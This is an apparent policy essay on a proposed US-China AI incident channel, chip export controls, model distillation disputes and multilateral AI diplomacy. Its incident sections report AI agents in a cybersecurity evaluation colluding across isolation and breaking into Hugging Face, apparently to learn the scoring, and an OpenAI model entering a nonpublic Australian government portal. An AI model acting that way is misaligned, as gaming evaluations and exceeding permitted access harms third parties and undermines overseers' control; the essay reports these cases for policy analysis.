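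If the boarding had gone ahead, Washington would have needed to explain it quickly. But it is unclear which channel it would have used, because the two militaries are working on a separate agreement on crisis communications, according to ABC News. A person caught the mistake just in time, which shows why people should stay involved in military decisions, as Bessent says the presidents agreed in Shenzhen.

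### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, the American model-sharing platform. In August METR, an independent evaluator, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. It found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had been communicating, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

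Both companies are American, so on a narrow reading Washington would have had nothing to tell Beijing. A broader rule would have covered the case, because Chinese companies publish their open-weight models on Hugging Face. If the agents had tampered with those models' files, users in both countries could have downloaded the altered versions. Washington could have helped by telling Beijing early which files to avoid until Hugging Face had checked them.

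American officials could not have explained the cause right away, since METR's findings about the agents' aims came out weeks later. If they had waited for a full account, their alert would have come too late to protect anyone. If they had sent it on the first day, they would have had to admit that they didn't know the cause, and Chinese officials would have had to decide whether to believe that no person had ordered the attack. This is a good reason to separate the alert from the explanation. The first message could be due within hours and contain only facts already known, and the sender could add the cause once investigators found it.

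An early warning would also have revealed to Beijing that OpenAI's unreleased agents could break into a well-defended company. That information was sensitive, but it came out anyway when the case became public, so Washington would have given up only a few weeks of secrecy to protect the people who used the files.

### The breach of an Australian portal

The delay was longer in the other case. In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered nonpublic parts of an Australian government service that reports statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance program. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records, EconoTimes reports. The Australian government learned of the breach only in September, two to four months later. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable,"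 according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

The US-China channel would not have helped Australia, which is not a party to it. But the same thing could happen to a Chinese ministry, and Washington cannot pass on a warning it has not received. The delay came before any message between governments could have been sent. The remedy would be better monitoring if the company had been slow to notice the breach, or a legal deadline if it had noticed but been slow to report it.

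California has such a deadline. Its 2025 law gives frontier developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident," or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. But the reports go to the state's emergency services office, not to Washington. The definition also depends largely on physical harm. It includes loss of control that causes death or injury, and models that deceive their developers in ways that make a catastrophe more likely. A trespass in a statistics portal would probably not qualify.

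China's deadlines are shorter. Since November 2025, companies there have had to report major cybersecurity incidents within four hours, or within one hour if they run critical infrastructure. Those rules are mainly for organizations that suffer a breach, and are less clear about what a Chinese developer must do when its own agent breaks into a foreign network. Both governments would have to fix their domestic rules before they could promise each other prompt alerts.

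The portal case also shows that the victim and the developer may judge seriousness differently. OpenAI could reasonably point out that nobody's medical records were exposed, while the Australian prime minister objected to an American company's machine entering a government system at all. Under a threshold based on the damage done, Washington might never alert Beijing to a similar breach, and Beijing would be furious to discover it on its own.

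### The cryptographic weaknesses announced on 5 December

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, they said they had told the US government first. They did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods.

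The United States then briefed Britain. The British cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, involved algorithms now in use, and posed no immediate threat, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) from the cybersecurity news site The Record. None of these public accounts mentions a private warning to China.

The models did what their testers asked, so this was not an accident. But a broad channel might still cover such a discovery, because Chinese banks and ministries rely on encryption too. This kind of discovery is also the hardest to share. A government that knew the method might be able to read other countries' messages, and American intelligence agencies would gain from any delay in China's defenses. Telling Britain carried much less risk because it is a close ally that already shares intelligence with Washington.

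A government can still give a rival the advice without revealing the method. The companies say the weaknesses do not affect the newer US post-quantum standards, which are public and designed to withstand future quantum computers. Chinese engineers can adopt those standards, or similar ones, without American help. The companies' statement in effect warned Beijing on the same day as everyone else. A private message a few weeks earlier would have given Chinese organizations a head start, but it would also have given Chinese mathematicians a strong hint about where to look for the weaknesses.

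### How high to set the threshold

A low threshold for alerts can make the channel useless, because serious incidents are rare compared with odd behavior that turns out to be harmless.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that monitoring software at American companies logs 1,000 unusual events in a month, and 5 of them are serious. An automatic filter catches 90 percent of the serious events and wrongly flags 2 percent of the rest. It then finds:

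- 5 × 0.90 = 4.5 serious events;
- 995 × 0.02 = 19.9 harmless ones.

Washington would send about 24 alerts that month, and roughly 20 would be false alarms, even though the filter catches 90 percent of misuse and wrongly flags only 2 percent of harmless activity. The table shows how these numbers change if officials loosen or tighten the filter.

| Filter | Serious events caught, out of 5 | False alarms | Share of alerts that are real |
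|---|---|---|---|
| Loose: catches 98%, wrongly flags 10% | 4.9 | 99.5 | 5% |
| Middle: catches 90%, wrongly flags 2% | 4.5 | 19.9 | 18% |
| Strict: catches 60%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 3.0 | 1.0 | 75% |

With the loose filter, Beijing would receive more than three alerts a day, and the duty officers would soon stop reading them carefully. With the strict filter, an alert would nearly always deserve attention, but Washington would not report two of the five serious events. If Beijing learned of one of those on its own, it might suspect a cover-up.

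The best setting depends on how much worse a missed incident is than a false alarm. The middle filter produces about 4.4 false alarms for each real alert. Sending every alert is worthwhile only if failing to report a serious incident would do more than 4.4 times as much harm as a false alarm. That is surely true of an agent loose in a power grid, but not of a chatbot that sent a few strange emails.

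People can improve on the filter by checking its results before anyone contacts Beijing. If reviewers kept 95 percent of the real alerts from the middle filter and wrongly kept 10 percent of the false ones, about 4.3 real alerts and 2 false ones would remain. Two-thirds of the alerts sent to Beijing would then be real. The review would delay them by a few hours, and reviewers would need to be quick because an agent can do a great deal in that time.

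The volume of incidents could be high. CLTR, a British research organization, counted 1,664 incidents of AI acting out of control up to August 2026, according to Huxiu. July had 306 of them, or about ten a day. Most were presumably minor, and nobody could pass on ten a day and expect a rival to treat each as an emergency.

The two governments could therefore use the channel for the few urgent cases and exchange a list of lesser ones every month. The monthly list would let each side see what the other considers minor, and would build the record of cases that Yuyuan Tantian wants.

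For urgent cases, the trigger for an alert should depend on facts that officials can establish within hours. They can usually tell in that time whether an agent has entered a network in the other country and whether it is still running, but the final damage and the model's "intentions" take weeks to establish. A rule based on crossing the border would have covered a Chinese version of the Australian breach. It would also produce some alerts about minor intrusions, which the sender could mark as minor.

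### Where rivals can cooperate safely

An incident channel deals with one event at a time. The two countries could also watch for misuse continuously, but they would have to exchange more information. In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) judge the risk of cooperating in a given area by whether it could advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a partner an opportunity to do harm. They conclude that verification research and the development of shared protocols may be suitable areas.

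An agreed format for incident messages is a shared protocol, so it does well on all three questions. The two sides could write it and practice with invented incidents before either had anything embarrassing to report. Other tools for monitoring misuse involve current information about real people, companies and weaknesses. Bucknall and colleagues wrote their questions about research cooperation, but the ratings below apply them to monitoring misuse.

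| Tool | What it could leak | Could it aid surveillance? | Could it aid an attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat reports | How a company spotted the misuse, and who its customers are | Yes, if reports name users | Yes, if they describe flaws that nobody has fixed |
| Screening of DNA orders | What drug companies and laboratories are working on | Only slightly | Yes, if the list of dangerous sequences gets out |
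| Marks on AI-made content | Which service made a file, and perhaps which user | Yes, more than any other tool here | To some extent, by helping forgers |
| Joint model tests | What a model can do, and the test questions | Hardly | Yes, for tests of hacking and biology |

#### Threat reports

AI companies look for customers who use their models for crime or espionage. They close those accounts and sometimes publish what they find. If the two countries exchanged such reports, a gang that lost access to an American model would have more trouble switching to a Chinese one.

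Espionage is an obvious obstacle. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude model to try to break into about 30 organizations. The US could hardly ask China to help catch hackers it thinks work for the Chinese government, and telling China how Anthropic detected the group would help future groups avoid detection.

Fraud is a better place to start because neither government wants its citizens robbed. According to Xinhua, Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that the two countries' cooperation against telecommunications and online fraud had produced good results and could go deeper. Even without a new agreement on AI, their police could exchange the scripts, fake voices and payment accounts that gangs use.

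Leaving users' names out of such exchanges would limit the harm. China's rules for chatbots treat some political speech as a violation, so a list of "misusers" could include someone who had asked an American model to help write a banned article. Investigators who need a name can request it for a particular case, and the other country's lawyers can refuse.

The other rule is to leave out software flaws until the maker has fixed them. Since 2021 Chinese law has required technology companies to report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within 48 hours of learning about them. American security researchers suspect that some of these reports reach Chinese intelligence. The Chinese government has similar reasons to distrust American agencies, which have kept flaws secret for their own use.

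The two countries have tried something similar before. In September 2015, Obama and Xi agreed that their governments would answer each other's requests for help with malicious cyber activity, and they set up a hotline for disputes. Meetings under the agreement continued in a new form into Trump's first term and then lapsed. The agreement was easy to make and to drop because it did not depend on shared technology or inspections.

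#### Screening of DNA orders

Someone who used an AI model to design a dangerous virus would still have to make it, and would probably order pieces of DNA from a company. Many such companies compare orders with a list of sequences from known pathogens and toxins, and check who the customer is. Screening in only one country leaves a gap, because a customer turned away by an American company can try a Chinese one.

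Drug companies do not want outsiders to see what DNA they order, and biologists do not want to publish a complete list of dangerous sequences. SecureDNA, a free system for screening DNA orders, uses cryptography to keep both secret. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (2024), by researchers from the United States, China and Europe, describes the method. SecureDNA scrambles both the order and the list with a secret key, which is split among several computers so that none of them holds all of it, and then compares the scrambled versions. The company making the DNA learns whether there is a match but does not see the list, and the computers that do the comparison do not learn what the customer ordered.

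This is the best method so far for watching for misuse without exposing secrets. The Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao and the American biologist Kevin Esvelt both helped write the paper, so people from the two countries have already worked on it together. Neither government would have to trust the other with its companies' orders, though each would want its own experts to check the software and hold part of the key.

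This method can miss an order split among several companies, because to notice it they would have to combine information that the system is designed to keep apart. AI can also redesign a toxin so that it works in much the same way but no longer resembles the original. In an experiment led by Microsoft researchers and published in *Science* in October 2025, screening programs missed many such redesigned proteins. Updated versions caught about 97 percent of those most likely to work. The researchers restricted access to some of their data because it could have helped someone evade the programs. American and Chinese screeners would need a similar arrangement for warning each other about new gaps.

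#### Marks on AI-made content

A common hidden label would help officials quickly tell whether a video was fake, for instance one that seemed to show a president announcing an attack.

Labels work best when the people making the content aren't trying to deceive anyone. A forger can strip out a file's metadata or use an open-weight model that adds no mark. Some companies hide a watermark in the image or sound itself, which is harder to remove, but sharing the detector is then risky because anyone who can run it repeatedly can alter a fake until the detector no longer flags it. If the two governments shared detectors, each could learn to make unmarked fakes, or to put a false mark on a genuine recording and dismiss it as AI.

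Labels also pose the greatest surveillance risk, because police can use them to trace a file to the service that made it, then ask that service for the user's name. People who make satire about officials would be easier to find, especially in China, and a joint system would help police extend the search to services abroad.

In a crisis, it would be safer to mark genuine messages. Each government could digitally sign its official recordings with a secret key and publish a second key that lets anyone check the signatures. A video without a valid signature would be suspect, whatever software had made it. The signatures would reveal nothing about private citizens or anyone's AI models. They would not help with leaked or secretly recorded videos, which would be unsigned even if real.

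#### Joint model tests

Running tests together would reveal more than the exchange of testing practices that Bessent expects. The results would show what a model can do, and an attacker might learn something from the questions. Hacking tests are a particular problem because realistic exercises that measure hacking skill are also good for training it.

The two governments could reduce these risks by testing an open-weight model, which anyone can already download. American and Chinese teams would each run the same harmless exercises on it and compare their scores. Because the model would be the same, any difference would come from the testers' methods. The international network of AI safety institutes, which does not include China, tried this in November 2024 with an open-weight model from Meta and found that small differences in setup could change the results. If American and Chinese testers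 could not get the same score on a harmless exercise, they would gain little from comparing results on biological weapons.

The most capable American models are closed, so this approach would leave them out. American testers can download a Chinese open-weight model without permission, as the Commerce Department's testers did with DeepSeek. Chinese testers cannot do the same with those American models, and OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in China. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* lists open models and China's access to American ones among the issues the dialogue must address. Instead of giving access, Washington could share results from its own tests, for example by stating whether a model had exceeded an agreed limit. Chinese officials would have to take its word unless the two sides had developed the kind of verification a binding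 treaty would need.

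## Do chip controls and copying disputes rule out agreement?

Two disputes over how Chinese companies build their models make both governments warier of sharing information. The United States restricts the chips these companies can use, and American security agencies accuse them of copying American models. China calls the restrictions coercion and defends the copying as normal practice. Both disputes worsened in the autumn of 2026, as the AI dialogue began.

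### What Chinese companies can buy

Since October 2022 the United States has expanded its export controls on AI chips and the machines that make them, with some reversals. It bans sales of the most advanced chips to China. According to Bessent, the best chip that Chinese companies can buy with a license is Nvidia's second-tier H200.

Few H200s have reached China. Stan reports that Washington cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 each, though James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026) puts the limit at 100,000. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department's head of export controls, told Congress that exports had been "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). By 19 August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000, according to Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China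 in Small Shipments* (2026). Together, that is less than 3 percent of what Washington had allowed the ten or so companies to buy.

In November Bessent blamed a "paucity of orders" from China, which is trying to develop its own chips. He thought China was probably many years behind. But ServerNews' *Таможня не даёт добро* (2026) ("Customs withholds its approval"), a Russian summary of a Reuters report, says Chinese companies' demand for the H200 was high and about 600,000 of the chips were sitting in Hong Kong in early November. Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, presumably to keep customers for Chinese chipmakers.

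Beijing does approve some imports case by case. James reports that most of each company's allowance must stay outside mainland China, which makes data centers abroad more important to Chinese developers.

### The rule of 16 November

Chinese companies have also rented American chips in other countries' data centers, which the older controls did not stop. On 16 November the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule to restrict this. Unusually, BIS (2026) said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it. Treasury Secretary Bessent, who leads the AI dialogue with China, therefore also leads one of the two bodies that wrote the latest restrictions.

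The law firm Morrison Foerster explains the two main requirements in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026):

- Suppliers need a license to send advanced chips to any data center that provides large amounts of computing to companies based in China or in other countries under a US arms embargo.
- Exporters need a license to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the user is an American company.

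A "large amount" under the rule means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. An H200 rates about 15,800 units, so the limit is roughly 760 of them. The estimate MIRI used for its draft treaty implies that this many chips would need about four years to perform 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's law. The limit is therefore high enough for ordinary business customers but too low for a company training a frontier model. This is deliberate, since the rule's aim, as quoted in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026), is to hinder the use of American chips "to train advanced SI models."

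Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, notes an exception for the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use. Chinese companies can also rent capacity inside the United States, where American officials can more easily monitor them and cut them off. Data centers that already serve Chinese customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a license.

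The effect could be large. Stan's *China weighs response to new US AI chip curbs* (2026) cites a forecast by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that the source the rule targets would provide nearly a third of China's advanced computing. Moonshot, which usually releases a major model every six months, expects that interval to stretch to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to people quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

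The rule also affects countries whose support China is seeking. Indonesia and Brazil signed WAICO's founding agreement in July, and four months later the United States classed both as places from which chips were unusually likely to be diverted. China can cite this classification when it tells developing countries that American security rules keep technology from them.

### Copying American models

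Distillation means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. In 2024, for example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had another OpenAI model translate them, and built 10,750 training examples in two languages, which they used to further train an Alibaba model. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese documents, describes the practice's spread since then from universities into industry. Distillation can't reproduce everything a leading model does, and developers still need advanced chips. But it saves computing power, so it weakens the effect of the chip controls.

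NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), published on 8 September, formally accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American companies' models on an industrial scale. The three American security agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate research technique, but object to the scale and method of these campaigns. They say the companies have sent millions of requests since late 2024, through resellers and proxy services that hid where the requests came from, in breach of the American companies' terms of use. They think the Chinese government probably knew.

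At talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials called distillation a standard technique and said they were open to acting against theft of intellectual property, but they promised nothing specific. Later that month the Commerce Ministry said that many American companies had themselves distilled Chinese models (CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026)). In October the ministry credited China's progress to long-term research and investment. The documents Reuters reviewed do not fully support either government, because they encourage companies to use distillation but contain no instruction to distill American models.

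It is unclear how far copying explains the narrowing gap between US and Chinese models. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers copying the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several, along with better engineering, algorithms and data. All three spoke anonymously, and each side has an interest in the answer it gave.

Z.AI's recent models provide some evidence for each. The company had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November but missed the date, partly because American safeguards against distillation had become more effective, one person told The Business Times. That would suggest copying matters. But on 23 November Z.AI released GLM-5.4, with 750 billion parameters, and said a new design let it match models about three to four times as large. If that is right, Chinese engineers are also making progress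 of their own.

The coming months may not show how important copying has been to China's AI progress. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic strengthened its safeguards in October, for example by preventing users from editing earlier parts of a conversation to draw out a model's reasoning. A slowdown in China after that would ordinarily suggest that copying had been important. But the new chip rule took effect only weeks later, so it will be hard to tell whether the safeguards or the rule caused any slowdown.

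### Three views of the link to safety talks

China's ministries come closest to arguing that export controls destroy the trust that talks need. On 17 November the Foreign Ministry called the new rule economic coercion and said it went against the two sides' common understandings (Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026)). The Commerce Ministry said the rule departed from what the two presidents had agreed. It called for a return to consultation and threatened countermeasures if Washington did not comply (Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026)). If Beijing thinks Washington has broken one understanding, it has reason to doubt the next. But neither ministry said the AI dialogue would have to wait.

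A different view is that controls give Washington something to trade. Officials seem to act on this idea more than they argue for it. Stan, citing Bloomberg, describes an unwritten bargain behind the trade truce, in which Washington holds off on new technology restrictions and China keeps supplying critical minerals. Trump lent some support to this account on 16 November when, as Tang (2026) reports in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, he suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have delayed some chip restrictions to avoid a "blow up" with China. That restraint protected trade and the wider relationship but did not produce any commitment on AI safety. The US trade representative said chip controls did not come up at the Beijing summit in May.

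Washington could still try to make such a trade. It has little to gain by offering more H200s while Beijing is blocking purchases of the ones Washington has already approved. Licenses for overseas computing would be a better offer, because companies like Moonshot badly want access to it. They would also suit an ongoing commitment, such as testing models before release, because Washington can cut off rented computing if China stops complying but can't take back chips that have already been delivered.

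People who think the US should lead would object that the computing would help China catch up. The exchange also creates a problem for people who want more safety cooperation, because if Washington provides computing in return for cooperation once, Beijing will have a reason to hold back the next piece until Washington offers something more. That might be tolerable for a testing standard, but neither country should have to give something in return for a warning that an AI agent has escaped.

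Bessent holds that AI safety talks can be kept separate from the dispute over chips. He told CNBC after the Shenzhen meeting that a rule on human involvement in military action had "nothing to do with competition," and in the same interview defended the new chip restrictions. China's Commerce Ministry has sometimes acted as if it agrees. On 20 October it condemned an American order that civilian federal agencies stop using Chinese AI, but in the same statement said it hoped Washington would "make good use of the China-U.S. AI dialogue mechanism" (Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026)).

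### What happened after each new restriction

On four occasions, Washington imposed new chip controls and Beijing did not publicly break off contact, which suggests that the controls do not make talks impossible.

| American action | What followed |
|---|---|
| October 2023: tighter controls on AI chips | Biden and Xi agreed a month later to hold talks on AI |
| 8 September 2026: advisory on distillation | The first session of the new AI dialogue took place within two weeks |
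| 19–20 October 2026: sanctions on five Chinese companies over AI trade secrets; news of the order on federal agencies | Beijing protested but asked Washington to use the dialogue |
| 16 November 2026: rule on overseas computing | Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen three days later |

The October sanctions concerned a former Google engineer convicted of stealing trade secrets. According to *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex* (2026), Beijing promised "necessary measures" in reply but did not specify them.

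Beijing has broken off talks for other reasons, suspending some official talks with Washington over Taiwan in 2022 and 2024. Perhaps Chinese leaders see Taiwan as a uniquely serious issue and chips as a commercial dispute, however angry their statements. That would fit all six cases, but so would other explanations. For example, relations were worse in 2022 than in late 2026, and Beijing had less to lose by staying away from talks.

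Four cases in which the talks continued are also weak evidence. If each new restriction had a one-in-three chance of stopping the talks, four in a row would still pass without a break about 20 percent of the time (⅔ × ⅔ × ⅔ × ⅔). The cases aren't independent, since three of them fall within ten weeks of the same trade truce. Washington also chooses when to act, and if Lutnick did delay some restrictions for fear of the reaction, the record leaves out the moments when Beijing was most likely to leave the talks.

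The Shenzhen summit was an especially easy test of the talks, because Xi was hosting the leaders of the whole region and refusing to see Trump would have spoiled it. The AI dialogue's working session, due in November, would have been a better test, because Beijing could have postponed it quietly with few consequences. No account of that session had appeared by 5 December. If Beijing postponed it in protest, the last row of the table would count against Bessent's view.

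The record therefore shows that new controls don't always end talks. They may still keep the talks shallow, since everything the two governments have agreed to so far requires little trust.

### Where the disputes would do most harm

An incident channel could probably survive both disputes. A warning that an AI agent has entered a power company's network doesn't help anyone build a chip or copy a model, and the country receiving it benefits whatever its position on export controls.

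A binding limit on training would be much harder to agree on while the controls remain. MIRI's draft would make each country register its AI chips. A Chinese company that registered its chips honestly might give Washington proof that some of them were smuggled. Washington could promise not to use the register to enforce its export controls, but members of Congress who want to track chips more closely would probably object. Without that promise, Beijing would have a strong reason to leave chips out, and inspectors would not know whether a missing chip was evidence of secret training or only of smuggling.

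Distillation makes joint testing harder. A Chinese government tester checking whether an American model could help build a weapon would send it thousands of difficult questions and study how it reasoned. A company trying to copy the model through distillation would do much the same. American developers' safeguards against copying could therefore block the tester, and the developers would worry about where the answers went. Open-weight models would not raise this problem.

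The accusation also involves Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, which make some of China's best models, so a technical exchange without them would be of limited use. Zhou wrote in mid-October that Washington had not put any company on the Entity List, its main export blacklist, over distillation. If it listed one, American engineers might need licenses to share technical details with that company, even about safety.

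The two governments could reduce this problem by agreeing on what counts as theft. Washington accepts that some distillation is legitimate, and Chinese officials said in Chengdu that they were open to acting against theft. The governments could start with conduct that is easy to identify, such as using false identities to open thousands of accounts. That would give American companies a reason to treat some Chinese requests as honest, though it would not stop copying.

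### The trade truce and the new Congress

The trade truce, which expires on 10 January 2027, affects the AI dialogue because Bessent and He Lifeng have led both the trade and AI talks.

If Trump and Xi extend the truce when they meet in Miami in mid-December, Bessent and He Lifeng will keep meeting and can keep AI on the agenda. If the truce lapses and tariffs rise, the two men will have little time for anything but tariffs, and Beijing could suspend the whole trade mechanism, including the AI talks. Another short extension, like the two months agreed in September, would force officials to meet again soon, but each side might save its concessions for the next deadline.

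Both governments have ways to apply pressure before then. China suspended its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States after the presidents met in 2025, but only until 27 November 2026, so the ban will return unless China extends the suspension. Washington can soften or tighten its new chip rule through the licenses it grants. It is taking public comments until 19 January, nine days after the truce expires, and could revise the rule afterwards. Given these dates, chips will probably come up in the trade talks, despite what Bessent says about keeping competition separate from safety.

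Giving the AI dialogue its own staff and meeting schedule would protect it better than any promise to keep AI separate from other disputes. A channel run by technical officials could continue while Bessent and He argued over tariffs, just as meetings between the American and Soviet navies continued through several crises.

The congressional elections of 3 November also add uncertainty. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts see shifting politics in Washington, the chip restrictions and the unfinished tariff deal as tests of the two countries' détente. The new Congress meets on 3 January, a week before the truce expires. Trump does not need its approval to exchange warnings with Beijing, so the election result matters little to the incident channel.

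Congress could matter a great deal to any bargain over chips. The House has passed a bill to bring remote access under the export controls. Senators have proposed letting Congress review licenses for advanced chips, which would make it harder for Trump to offer those chips to Xi. Bills that don't become law before 3 January will lapse, but the new Congress will probably reintroduce them, since many members of both parties want tighter controls. Morrison Foerster also mentions predictions that Congress will closely scrutinize how the administration has handled chips leaking to China.

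A formal treaty would need two-thirds of the Senate, and it is hard to imagine that many senators voting for one that relaxed chip controls. Trump could make a less formal agreement without the Senate, but his successor could drop it in January 2029. Chinese negotiators saw this happen when the Geneva channel did not continue after the last change of president.

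## Would China withdraw from multilateral AI safety efforts?

If the trade truce collapsed, China could stop talking to the United States about AI but keep all its seats in international bodies. It could also stay in those bodies and contribute nothing. Governments have withdrawn from cooperation on other subjects in all five relevant ways.

| Form of withdrawal | Example from outside AI |
|---|---|
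| Formal exit | Japan left the International Whaling Commission over its ban on commercial whaling |
| Suspending talks | China broke off climate talks with the United States in August 2022 |
| Refusing to sign | China, Russia and the United States never signed the 1997 treaty banning antipersonnel landmines |
| Taking part without substance | The members of the Conference on Disarmament still meet in Geneva but have not produced a treaty since 1996 |
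| Moving to a rival forum | Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger left West Africa's main regional bloc for their own Alliance of Sahel States |

China can formally withdraw only from an organization that has member states, and most AI safety efforts have none. A state cannot resign from a summit declaration, or from the UN's scientific panel, whose 40 experts serve in a personal capacity. China could leave the International Telecommunication Union, but it would lose its say over radio frequencies and satellite orbits as well as AI. The ISO/IEC committee on AI standards would be easier to leave, but Chinese companies would then have no part in writing standards that their foreign customers may ask for.

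### What each country signed

The table lists the main multilateral events in order. REAIM stands for Responsible AI in the Military Domain, a series of summits started by the Netherlands and South Korea. None of the declarations is legally binding.

| Event | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| REAIM, The Hague, February 2023 | Signed | Signed |
| Bletchley summit, November 2023 | Signed | Signed |
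| Two UN resolutions on AI, March and July 2024 | Proposed one, accepted the other | Proposed one, accepted the other |
| Seoul summit, leaders' declaration, May 2024 | Not invited | Signed |
| Seoul summit, ministers' statement, May 2024 | Attended, did not sign | Signed |
| REAIM, Seoul, September 2024 | Attended, did not sign | Signed |
| Network of AI safety institutes, November 2024 | Not a member | Founding member |
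| First International AI Safety Report, January 2025 | Backed it | Backed it |
| Paris summit, February 2025 | Signed | Refused |
| UN resolution creating the scientific panel and Global Dialogue, August 2025 | Accepted | Accepted |
| REAIM, A Coruña, February 2026 | Did not sign | Did not sign |
| Second International AI Safety Report, February 2026 | Backed it | Declined |
| UN vote appointing the panel's members, February 2026 | For | Against |
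| New Delhi summit, February 2026 | Signed | Signed |
| UN Global Dialogue, Geneva, July 2026 | Took part | Took part at working level |

Seoul's May summit has two rows because the hosts followed the invitation list from Bletchley and invited China only to the ministers' meeting, according to CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit*. Ten countries and the European Union signed the leaders' declaration, and 27 countries and the EU signed the ministers' statement the next day (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024)). Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji's participation* (2024) lists China among the governments at the ministers' sessions, but China is not among the signatories in AI Seoul Summit's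 *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). It is unclear whether Beijing disliked the text or resented its exclusion from the leaders' session.

DW (2025) reported that the United States and Britain declined to sign the Paris summit statement, which China supported, and that Vice President JD Vance warned that "excessive regulation" would deter innovation. Britain's spokesperson instead complained that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, which counted 61 signatories. A government may therefore refuse to sign because it finds a text too strong or too weak.

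Both governments could have signed seven of these declarations. China signed four and the United States five. The United States signed all four declarations put to it under Biden and one of three under Trump. China's choices depend more on the subject. It signed three of the four civilian declarations and one of the three military ones.

The summits on military AI have lost support from both countries. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) notes that the A Coruña document was the first in the series that neither country backed. Of the 85 states that attended, 40 had endorsed it by late February, compared with more than 60 for the 2024 text. Five more have since endorsed it, judging by the list in Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026).

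The document China refused to sign in 2024 affirmed human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, a principle Xi accepted with Biden in Lima two months later. Beijing seems to have been willing to affirm the principle jointly with Washington, but not to sign a long document that other countries had written. The United States is selective too. RSIS reports that in 2025, every nuclear-armed state voted against or abstained on a UN resolution on the risks of combining AI with nuclear weapons.

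China's signature in New Delhi is weak evidence of commitment to safety, because the text required so little that even the Trump administration could sign it. At Bletchley, 28 countries and the EU warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" (UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023)). The New Delhi declaration, published by the AI Impact Summit (2026), has 87 countries among its endorsers, but the word "safety" does not appear in it. Its two-paragraph passage on security praises "industry-led voluntary measures".

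The two countries differ more clearly in their UN votes. The General Assembly created the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue in August 2025 (United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*). When the Assembly appointed the panel's members, the United States demanded a recorded vote and called the panel and the dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" (United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*). The appointments passed by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in opposition. China voted with the majority, as did America's allies in Europe and Asia, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday.

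### Why states leave organizations

Research on fields other than AI gives some idea of how often governments formally leave international organizations, and why. *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas 2026) draws on a list of 488 exits since 1914. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas compiled the list mainly from news reports, because no central register exists, and added material from organizations' archives and other sources. It covers only formal, treaty-based organizations with at least three member states, a secretariat and regular meetings. About a fifth of the exits were suspensions, in which other members forced a country out. The other 387 were voluntary.

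That is three or four withdrawals a year worldwide. A typical country belongs to dozens of organizations and leaves one every few decades. The rate has not risen recently, despite the publicity around Brexit and Trump. By some calculations, governments carry out about 10 percent of their threats to leave, and about half of those that leave later return.

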